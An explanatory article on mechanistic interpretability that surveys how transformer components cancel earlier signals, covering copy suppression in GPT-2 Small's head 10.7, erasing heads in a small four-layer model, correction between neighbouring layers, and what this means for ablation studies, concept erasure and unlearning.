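# How neural networks erase their own internal signals, and what this means for concept erasure and unlearning

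## How parts of a transformer write, read and cancel information

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer adds to a running vector that later layers read. After training, some parts of the stack counteract others. For example, an early part may raise a token's score and a later part may lower it. If a researcher switches off the early part, the later part no longer has that increase to counteract, so the output changes less than the early part's contribution would suggest.

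Opposition of this kind is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. It also matters for concept erasure and unlearning, because the models people apply these techniques to already have their own ways of cancelling signals and making up for lost ones. Concept erasure edits the vectors inside a running model so that a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, can no longer be read from them. Unlearning changes the model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data.

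### What the components read and write

A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then reads the vector at each token position and adds a new vector to it. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: at any point it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. After the last layer, at one position,

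r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding and each c is the output of one component. Since the stream is a sum, no component can overwrite another in the way a computer program overwrites a variable. It can only add a vector that points the other way. A direction in this space is a vector that carries one piece of information, for instance that the next token is probably "Paris".

Attention heads move information between positions. To update a position, a head assigns attention weights to that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the residual stream at each of these positions by a value matrix W_V, takes the weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the stream at the position being updated. Where a head attends and what it writes depend on different matrices, so researchers can study them separately. The matrix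 product W_O W_V describes what the head writes. If this matrix maps a direction to a positive multiple of itself, the head copies the information it reads along that direction, while a negative multiple means it writes the opposite.

The other half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons has two vectors of weights, a read vector and a write vector. The neuron takes the dot product of its read vector with the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its write vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A neuron strengthens what it detects if its write vector points in the same direction as its read vector, and removes some of it if the two point in opposite directions.

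### From the residual stream to token scores

To make a prediction, the model normalises the final residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, raw scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities. The normalisation step, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

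Apart from that division the whole step is linear. Treat the divisor σ as a constant, fold the learned scale into the token's row w, and (leaving out constant offsets) the logit of a token splits into one share per component:

logit = (w·e + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) / σ

Direct logit attribution computes one of these shares. It multiplies a single component's output by the unembedding, with σ fixed at its value from the ordinary run, to find how much that component raises or lowers each token's logit.

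The logit lens applies the unembedding to the entire residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, and observed that GPT-2's intermediate predictions converge gradually on the final one and often come close to it long before the last layer.

The logit lens and direct logit attribution both ignore what later layers do, so they can mislead when those layers cancel information. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a token the logit lens ranks highest at layer 10 may be gone by the last layer. Direct logit attribution assumes that a direction, once written, survives to the end of the stream, and *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) points out that an erasing component breaks that assumption. The newer Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations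 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, partly accounts for later layers by replacing them with one linear map, averaged over a thousand prompts. Because the map is an average, it cannot show what a particular eraser did on a particular prompt.

Holding σ fixed introduces an error of its own. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked direct logit attribution for every attention head of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, by subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. On average, the attribution error was 49% of the size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. Small attributed values in models with LayerNorm are therefore somewhat suspect.

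### Why a network might clear its own stream

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and far more components than that read from it and write to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. Anything written to the stream stays there until a later component writes its negative.

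"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" conjectured that, because the residual stream is crowded, some heads and neurons do "memory management" by reading directions that other layers have set and writing the negative, which frees the space. Two signs in the weights suggested this. Some neurons have read and write weights with a strongly negative cosine similarity. Some heads have large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V and attend mostly to the current token, so they write the negative of what is already there.

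Elhage and colleagues presented these as hints that some components clear space, but they also raised the possibility that such components delete information only under certain conditions. Clearing space should not change the prediction if it happens after every component that uses the information has read it, whereas conditional deletion is part of how the model arrives at its answer. The same pattern of weights could do either, so telling them apart takes experiments on running models. Janiak and colleagues defined clearing space in a way that such experiments can use. One component writes information, later components read and use it, and then an erasing component reads it too and writes its negative.

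### Removing a part to see what it did

The standard experiment is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's output during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to prediction) and observes what changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual versions. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on another input chosen at random.

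A head's output can be split into its average and a variation specific to the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation keeps the average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

A replacement value can also do damage by misleading later layers. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and they call the loss of information itself deletion. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. They tested this on indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample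 ablation, so most of the damage from those methods was spoofing. This complicates any study of cancellation, because an eraser responds to whatever value the ablation supplies. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore treat each kind of ablation as a different and usually uncontrolled dose of the original signal.

Researchers can measure a component's importance in two ways, depending on which other components they hold fixed. The direct effect is the change in the output when they alter the component and keep all the others at their values from the intact run. Direct logit attribution approximates it. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define both formally in *The Hydra Effect* and observe that every change in the logits must arrive through some component's direct effect, because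 the residual stream is a sum. The total effect of removing a useful component is often much smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because the removal should also disrupt later components that rely on it.

### The same number from an eraser and from a backup

Suppose a head, the writer, adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct token, and a later head reads the writer's output and adds −0.7. Their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the writer removes both the 1.0 and the −0.7, because the later head no longer has the writer's output to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3.

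*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In this example, the logit falls by 0.3 and the direct effect falls by 1.0, so self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. By this measure, the network has repaired 70% of the damage, even though no component has replaced the writer's contribution and the correct token has lost all the support it got from the pair.

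A backup component can produce the same figure. It adds nothing while the writer works and adds 0.7 when the writer is missing.

| | Writer adds | Later component adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser, intact model | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Eraser, writer ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact model | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup, writer ablated | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

McGrath and colleagues, who found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model, illustrate the difference with a toy equation, y = x + f. In the intact network, x equals some input value u. If f = −x, the later part cancels the earlier one completely and y is always zero. If f is zero when x is intact and u when x is missing, y is always u. In both cases, setting x to zero has a direct effect of −u and a total effect of zero, even though only the second network delivers the signal. They call the second function self-repair, but "backup"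 is a safer word because an eraser also scores as self-repair on the measure above.

Removing only the later component from the intact model can distinguish an eraser from a backup. The logit rises from 0.3 to 1.0 if the component was an eraser and stays at 0.3 if it was a backup. But removing an irrelevant component also leaves the logit unchanged, so an unchanged logit doesn't show that the component is a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements on single components of the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead remove the writer first and then check which other components have become more important.

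Another test weakens the writer by degrees. With the writer at half strength, a proportional eraser adds −0.35, and plotting its contribution against the writer's strength gives a straight line. A component that switches on would stay at its resting value up to some threshold and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues ran graded tests and mostly found straight lines. They conclude that compensation comes from counterweights, components that were already opposing the signal in the intact model. The question is not settled, and Gong and colleagues interpret GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect objects differently. They report that removing the three main heads that copy the correct name lowers that name's lead over the competing name by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57. They attribute this to eight backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues could apply their intervention to ten heads of the same circuit; seven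 followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

Some of the repair may happen without any later head or neuron. Removing a component that points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the final normalisation divides what remains by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda calculate that this increases the existing logits by (S/S′ − 1) × logit, where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. For a logit of 15 and a divisor that shrinks by about 2%, the increase is roughly 0.3, as much as the total loss measured in the example above.

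### Three things called erasure

In natural erasure, a trained component cancels all or part of a direction that an earlier component wrote in the same forward pass. The weights don't change, so the earlier component writes that direction again on the next input.

Concept erasure is an edit that a person makes to a model's activations. Procedures such as LEACE remove the linearly readable trace of a concept from the residual stream at a chosen layer and leave the model's weights unchanged. Unlearning changes the weights. It can delete the knowledge or only suppress it, in which case the model still holds the knowledge but something keeps it from the output.

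Natural erasure might matter to concept erasure and unlearning because changing one part of a network alters what later parts do. Erasing a concept at layer 10 also removes the input of any later component that was opposing the concept, and it may leave in place a component that can write the concept again from other evidence in the text. Unlearning could train an eraser into the network. To lower the logit of a forbidden answer from 1.0 to 0.3, training can shrink the writer's contribution to 0.3, or it can leave the writer unchanged and build a later component that adds −0.7. Testing only the outputs cannot distinguish these cases, yet in the second a small change to the eraser would restore the answer in full. Ablation is the obvious way to check inside the model, but Ahmad and colleagues include the evaluation of unlearning among the uses of ablation that self-repair undermines. How often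 training builds an eraser is an empirical question, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to think it rare.

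## An attention head that suppresses repeated words in GPT-2 Small

The most thoroughly studied component that works against earlier ones is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It is head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) classes it as a negative head, defined as an attention head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that on ordinary web text the head mostly does one job, which they call copy suppression. It had looked like a defect in earlier studies, which found that it lowered the score of the correct answer on narrow tasks.

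### Copy suppression in three steps

When GPT-2 Small reads "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the context. Head 10.7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including "war", which completes the phrase.

To find out how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of the loss it saves. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

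- the logit lens, applied just before the head, ranked a token from the context among the ten likeliest to come next;
- that token was one of the two the head attended to most;
- it was also one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sample qualified. In one case, the text was "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", and the earlier layers had predicted a second "Adobe" instead of "passwords".

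### What the weights show

McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps separately, using only the weights.

For the writing step, the researchers assumed that the head attends fully to a position that holds one token and nothing else. They represented the token by its embedding after the first MLP layer, which GPT-2 Small relies on more than the raw embedding. Multiplying this vector by the head's W_O W_V and then by the unembedding gives the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary. 84.70% of tokens were among the ten whose logits fell most when the head attended to them. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, the figure was 78.24%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

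The attention step needs a vector that represents the model's current prediction. McDougall and colleagues used the predicted token's unembedding vector, since a residual stream pointing in this direction gives that token a high logit. They computed how strongly the head would attend from this vector to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the head would attend most strongly to the predicted token itself.

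In this second result, the head is responding to what the model is about to output, not just attending to earlier copies of the current token. The two could be confused because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the unembedding vector with the embedding of the current token, and the match became much weaker.

### How much of the head's effect this accounts for

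The weights show that the head can suppress copies, but it might do other things on real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained.

At each position, the head adds up one vector from each token it can attend to. The researchers kept only the vectors from the 5% of tokens that the logit lens rated most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. From each vector they kept, they used only the part along the token's own unembedding direction, and only if that part was negative. At "and", for example, the only part of the vector from "love" that remains is the part that lowers the logit for "love".

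They compared predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, then

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when the two models agree exactly. They averaged D over OpenWebText twice, once with the stripped-down head and once with the head's whole direct effect replaced by its mean. The share of the effect preserved is

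1 − D(stripped-down) / D(removed)

This came to 76.9%, meaning that the stripped-down head disturbed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head did. The figure does not measure how often the head suppresses copies. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it draws on preserved 95.2%.

The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the attended token, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons". The stripped-down version suppresses only the exact token, which may account for part of the missing 23.1%.

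Other gaps are more serious. The stripped-down head recovers 82% of the full head's average benefit to the loss but only 45% of the absolute change in loss per token, so it misses much of what the head does on individual predictions. Head 10.7 scores highest, but the same kind of restriction also preserves more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so the score is less specific to copy suppression than it looks.

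The largest gap is in explaining how strongly the head attends to each token it keeps, because the stripped-down head reuses the original head's attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed these weights from the unembedding directions alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. Something else in the residual stream also affects where the head attends, but they could not identify it. They do not claim to explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

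### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first drew attention to head 10.7 while studying indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a prompt ending in "Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The paper scored the model by the logit of the correct name ("John", which appears only once) minus the logit of the repeated name ("Mary"). This logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

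Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "Mary" occurs twice, and others use this information to steer attention away from "Mary". Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to "John" and copy it to the output.

To find the heads that act directly on the logits, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. This lowered the logit difference for name movers, as expected, but raised it for heads 10.7 and 11.10. These two heads also attend to "John", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when those predictions are wrong. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which uses only the model's weights,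 also classifies both heads as suppressing names.

Copy suppression explains why a trained model would contain heads that make the right answer less likely. The name movers predict "John", which is already in the context, so the negative heads lower its score. On this task the copied word happens to be correct, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's answer.

The same account also covers anti-induction, in which some heads lower the logit of the token that should come next when a random sequence of tokens repeats. McDougall and colleagues measured anti-induction, and suppression on the indirect-object task, in heads from several model families. They found that heads that did one strongly tended to do the other. Anyone who had studied head 10.7 on only one of these tasks could have mistaken a general behavior for one specific to that task.

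### What happens when the name movers are gone

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Several other heads now contributed directly to the correct answer, and the researchers named the eight most influential the backup name movers. The negative heads also changed. Head 11.10 reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 began to increase it slightly.

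McDougall and colleagues measured how much of this self-repair came from the negative heads. They recorded the direct contribution of every component after the name movers to the logit difference, before the ablation (x) and after it (y). A component's share of the self-repair is its change, y − x, divided by the sum of these changes over all the later components. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair.

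Copy suppression switching off accounts for nearly all of that 39%. When McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, head 10.7 went from favouring "John" to attending almost equally to both names, with a gap of 0.08. For head 11.10, the gap was 0.0006. Without the name movers' prediction of "John", little drew the two heads' attention to that name, and they stopped suppressing it.

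The backup heads respond in the opposite way. In the intact model, the name movers' output reduces their attention to the correct name. Without that output, they attend to the name more and copy it.

| Heads | In the intact model | After the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | Attend to "John" and lower its logit | Attend to "John" less and lower it less |
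| Typical backup name movers (such as 10.6 and 10.10) | Mostly attend elsewhere and add little | Attend to "John" more and raise its logit |

The weights show the same contrast between negative heads and backup heads. Using 141 names, McDougall and colleagues tested how a later head would rank a name for attention if a name mover in layer 9 had just copied it. For both negative heads, the copied name had a median rank of 1, the highest. For backup heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2, its median rank was between 136 and 141, at or near the bottom.

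The backup heads also seem to respond to a different signal. Removing the unembedding direction of "John" from their input makes little difference to most of them, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output. Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the name movers' signal and found that five backup heads already oppose it weakly in the intact model. They also found that head 10.7 opposes it seven times as strongly as any other head they tested.

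Wang and colleagues suggested that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. However, McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so copy suppression, at least, does not require dropout.

### Why suppression lowers the loss

Lowering the probability of a likely word can improve a model's predictions. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.5 and "war" 0.2, and head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love" by 1. After the softmax, "love" has a probability of about 0.27 and "war" about 0.29. If the next word is "love", the loss rises by 0.62. If it is anything else, the loss falls by 0.38. Suppression therefore lowers the average loss when "love" is correct less than 38% of the time. This helps when the model gives repeated words too much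 probability, but it would increase the loss if the original estimate of 0.5 were accurate.

GPT-2 Small does seem to assign too much probability to repeated words. The later version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that ablating the head's direct path to the output raises the average loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03, while ablating its indirect paths adds about 0.002. The head, one of 144, therefore provides a small but real benefit on average, although it makes almost as many individual predictions worse as it makes better.

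The same logic links suppression to calibration. A model is well calibrated if the words to which it gives a 30% chance turn up 30% of the time. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head affects overconfidence and found that most heads increase it, while head 10.7 clearly reduces it. (They also write that removing the head makes the model under-confident, which is the opposite of what this measurement implies.)

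The head may have formed for a different reason than the one that makes it useful now. McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible origins: reducing overconfidence, correcting crude copying by earlier heads, and correcting a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The third cannot fully explain these heads, because the Pythia models use separate matrices. To test the second, they proposed checking saved copies of a model from different points in training to see whether negative heads appear when copying does.

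Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did something similar with three Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Early in training, all three temporarily favored the repeated, wrong name. At worst, after 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32% of the time, even though its general loss was still improving. Heads that copy the repeated name partly caused this, since replacing their output with an average improved the logit difference in every model.

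The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at that point. In the 160-million-parameter model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and the model had begun to recover. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted only the head's final weights into the 2,000-step model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same transplant moved it 68% and 41% of the way.

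This is good evidence that a model learns suppression on the way to competence. It fits the idea that suppression forms to correct crude copying, but Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first, and the order could come from the training data. A suppressing head can help or hurt on a given task, depending on which word's score it lowers. Unlike head 10.7, the Pythia head lowers the score of the wrong name, so it helps. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) suggests that a negative head in GPT-2 Medium does the same.

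McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression among them. They found copy suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each had a much smaller direct effect than head 10.7. On the indirect-object task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide clearly into positive and negative ones. The detailed account of head 10.7 therefore describes one small model, even if the general pattern is common.

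### What remains of a suppressed word

Elhage and colleagues considered two roles for such components, conditional deletion and clearing space. Head 10.7 fits conditional deletion better. Most of its effect on the loss goes straight to the output, and only one layer of attention heads comes after it, so its main use is unlikely to be clearing space for later components.

The head lowers a word's logit at one position, so "deletion" is still too strong a term for what it does. Just before the head acts, the logit lens often shows the suppressed word among the model's ten most likely predictions, and this was one of the conditions for counting a case as copy suppression. The word also remains at its earlier position in the text, where the head attended to it. On the indirect-object task, the model still answers "John" even though both negative heads lower that name's logit.

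The suppression also depends on the current prediction and the context. If "love" has not yet appeared in the text, head 10.7 has no earlier copy to attend to, so the prediction of "love" can reach the output without this suppression. The weights that produce the prediction are the same whether or not the word appeared earlier.

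## Layers that remove what earlier layers wrote

Head 10.7 mostly acts on the output, so it is poor evidence on whether networks also clear signals from the residual stream partway through the network. Janiak and colleagues looked for this in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They found an attention head in layer 0 whose output is almost gone two layers later, because six other heads write the negative of that output.

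### Measuring how much of a signal is left

To follow a component's output through the stream, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

Here b is the vector that a component wrote, and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the stream contains all of b, and a ratio of 0 means nothing is left along b's direction.

In a two-dimensional example, the stream starts at (1, −2) and a component writes b = (2, 1), so ‖b‖² = 5. With the stream as a, the ratio a·b/‖b‖² is 0 before the write, because a·b = 2 − 2 = 0. After the write, the stream is (3, −1), a·b = 6 − 1 = 5, and the ratio is 1. If a later component adds (−1.6, −0.8), the stream becomes (1.4, −1.8), a·b = 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, and the ratio drops to 0.2. With the later component's output as a, the ratio is −4/5 = −0.8, which means the later component removed 80% of b.

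The ratio measures the amount along a direction, regardless of which component wrote it. If an unrelated component now adds (1, 2), the ratio returns to 1, although nothing has restored the original signal. A fall can also mislead, because a later component might write the same fixed vector on every input, and that vector might happen to point against b. The ratio therefore needs a causal test alongside it.

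### One writer and six erasers

Janiak and colleagues ran GELU-4L on 300 random samples of its training data and tracked the output of every component. Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stood out. Its projection ratio is about 1 right after it writes its output, stays close to 1 through the end of layer 1, and drops to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently write in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of it. In the middle half of cases they remove between 70% and 113%, so they sometimes overshoot and leave a small signal in the opposite direction.

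For the causal test, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values, leaving the attention weights unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention stayed at 0.91, whereas L0H2's signal would still have disappeared if the heads were writing a fixed vector. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading L0H2's output. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, so later components probably remove some of the signal too.

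With its attention weights fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its input, apart from normalisation. Halving L0H2's output should therefore halve the part of the six erasers' output that counteracts it.

### Credit for a prediction the head did not cause

Direct logit attribution doesn't account for this erasure. When L0H2's output happens to align with a token's unembedding vector, the method gives L0H2 a positive score for that token and gives the components that erase its output a matching negative score.

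Janiak and colleagues compared the two scores at every position in 30 training samples. They took the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens and attributed it separately to L0H2 and to the part of the erasers' output that comes from reading L0H2. The correlation was −0.702. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasers cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. That is less than the 90.7% projection ratio above, but the slope covers only the part of L0H2's output that separates two particular tokens, while the ratio covers all of it.

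They also built prompts on which direct logit attribution fails. They picked four tokens that align with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each that makes the token the natural continuation. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". GELU-4L predicts "bottom", with a logit 1.07 higher than that of "top", and direct logit attribution shows L0H2 favouring "bottom". The researchers then replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text 300 times. Its attributed contribution hardly changed, even though the head no longer had any information about cupboards. The same treatment strongly affected the heads with the highest attributed contributions to these four predictions.

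This swap would have the same result if L0H2 gave "bottom" a small, constant push on every input. The erasure result makes that unlikely to matter, because layer 2 removes most of the push before it reaches the output. The researchers chose the tokens to provoke the failure, so the four prompts don't show how common it is. The correlation, which comes from ordinary text, is better evidence that the problem is routine for this head. Janiak and colleagues advise testing a component on prompts with different correct answers. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another run and lets later layers respond.

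### Was the signal finished with?

This evidence comes from one head in one very small model. Janiak and colleagues' definition of erasure also requires other components to use the signal before it is removed. L0H2's output lasts through layer 1, so other components could use it, but the experiments do not identify any that do. Nor do the experiments trace what later layers do with the freed direction. Clearing space is the most natural interpretation, but it remains an interpretation. If it is right, the erasers remove the signal after it has been used and are not hiding it.

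Erasers may be less necessary in larger models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the residual stream's norm in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer, or about eightfold over the model's 48 layers. Their favoured explanation is that normalisation makes an old signal hard to cancel but easy to overshadow with larger new ones. A signal present from the start and never erased would shrink to about an eighth of its original size relative to the stream, but its projection ratio would still be 1 because that ratio doesn't depend on the stream's norm.

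### Correction between neighbouring layers

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for opposition in larger models by comparing whole layers instead of single heads. A layer's contribution is everything its attention heads and MLP add to the stream at one position. The researchers averaged the cosine similarity of two layers' contributions over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, and it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

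In a 2026 revision, Patrawala and colleagues report that neighbouring layers tend to write in opposing directions in five of seven families of open models: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The similarity between neighbouring layers averages about −0.2 and goes as low as −0.4, and the effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart mostly write in perpendicular or similar directions. The two exceptions are Phi and GPT-2, perhaps because both use dropout. Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small therefore can't simply be an instance of this pattern.

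An average similarity of −0.2 is well below what chance would produce. For two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the similarity is only 1/√4096, or about 0.016. This understates the variation to expect between layers, because a layer's contributions mostly stay within 500 to 800 of those dimensions. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared each layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's on a different token, and got a standard deviation of 0.033. They count any similarity below −0.1, about three of these standard deviations below zero, as a correction. By that count, Llama 3.1 8B averages 7.6 corrections on the token "sustainability" and 12.4 on a line break, out of 31 pairs of neighbouring layers.

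Still, the amount removed is small compared with the amount removed in GELU-4L. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means a projection ratio of −0.2, so the second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

Training produces the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it is absent 5% of the way through training, begins to appear by 21%, and then grows stronger. MLP layers do most of the correcting, but attention also contributes.

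Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer opposes what the previous layer wrote or whether both layers only react to something earlier. They scaled the previous layer's contribution from zero to double before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition rose almost linearly with the scale, so it depends on what the previous layer wrote.

They then asked which parts of a contribution the next layer opposes. For small changes, a layer's response is roughly linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. From a symmetrised version of this matrix they obtained a set of directions, each with a number λ. If the earlier layer adds a vector v along one of these directions, the next layer's response along the same direction is λv, which leaves

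v + λv = (1 + λ)v

At λ = −1 the second layer removes v completely, and at λ = 0.5 it makes v 50% larger. For the 50 directions that individually account for the most variance in the earlier layer's contribution, and together for at least 15% of it, λ clustered around −1 and around 0.5. Where neighbouring layers showed no correction, λ clustered around 0. So the second layer cancels some directions and strengthens others, rather than shrinking the first layer's contribution evenly.

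### Erasing content or revising it

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones after gathering more context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might cancel the ones that don't fit. They call this the propose-and-reject hypothesis and say they have not tested it. The hypothesis fits their observations that corrections are more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, and that the number of corrections per token rises by about one for every thousand tokens of context.

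They also found evidence against a more mundane explanation, that layers routinely write too much and the next layer trims the excess. This could happen because normalisation hides the residual stream's magnitude from each layer. But trimming would shrink the whole contribution, and the Jacobian doesn't show that. The pattern also persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation differently.

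Clearing space also explains this reversal poorly. If erasure served only to free up space, it could happen at any point after a signal's last use. Here, almost all of the reversal happens in the next layer, so only one layer can use what was written. L0H2's output, by contrast, survives all of layer 1.

I think the evidence supports only a more general claim than erasure of specific content. Nobody has identified what the cancelled directions represent. Also, λ describes only the response along the original direction, so the calculation can't distinguish a layer that deletes information from one that cancels v while writing the same information in a different direction.

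The same doubt applies to a second study with a similar result. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B writes with the whole residual stream it reads, using ten maths word problems. After a short early phase in which layers strengthen the stream, the layers in the first half mostly write against it, and from around the middle, later layers reinforce it. They point out that this measure misses new features if a layer writes them while erasing old ones.

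### Reading knowledge from a middle layer

Researchers often look for knowledge inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the residual stream at one layer. If later layers can cancel or revise what the probe reads, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the fact in its answer.

One example comes from *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models of 2 to 9 billion parameters could count how often a letter occurs in a word. With three possible answers, most models did little better than chance. But probes on the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, including on words the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers widened the gap between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The paper describes this as suppression,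 but the gap would also widen if those layers only promoted the wrong answer. Probes also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information is lost between the word and that point.

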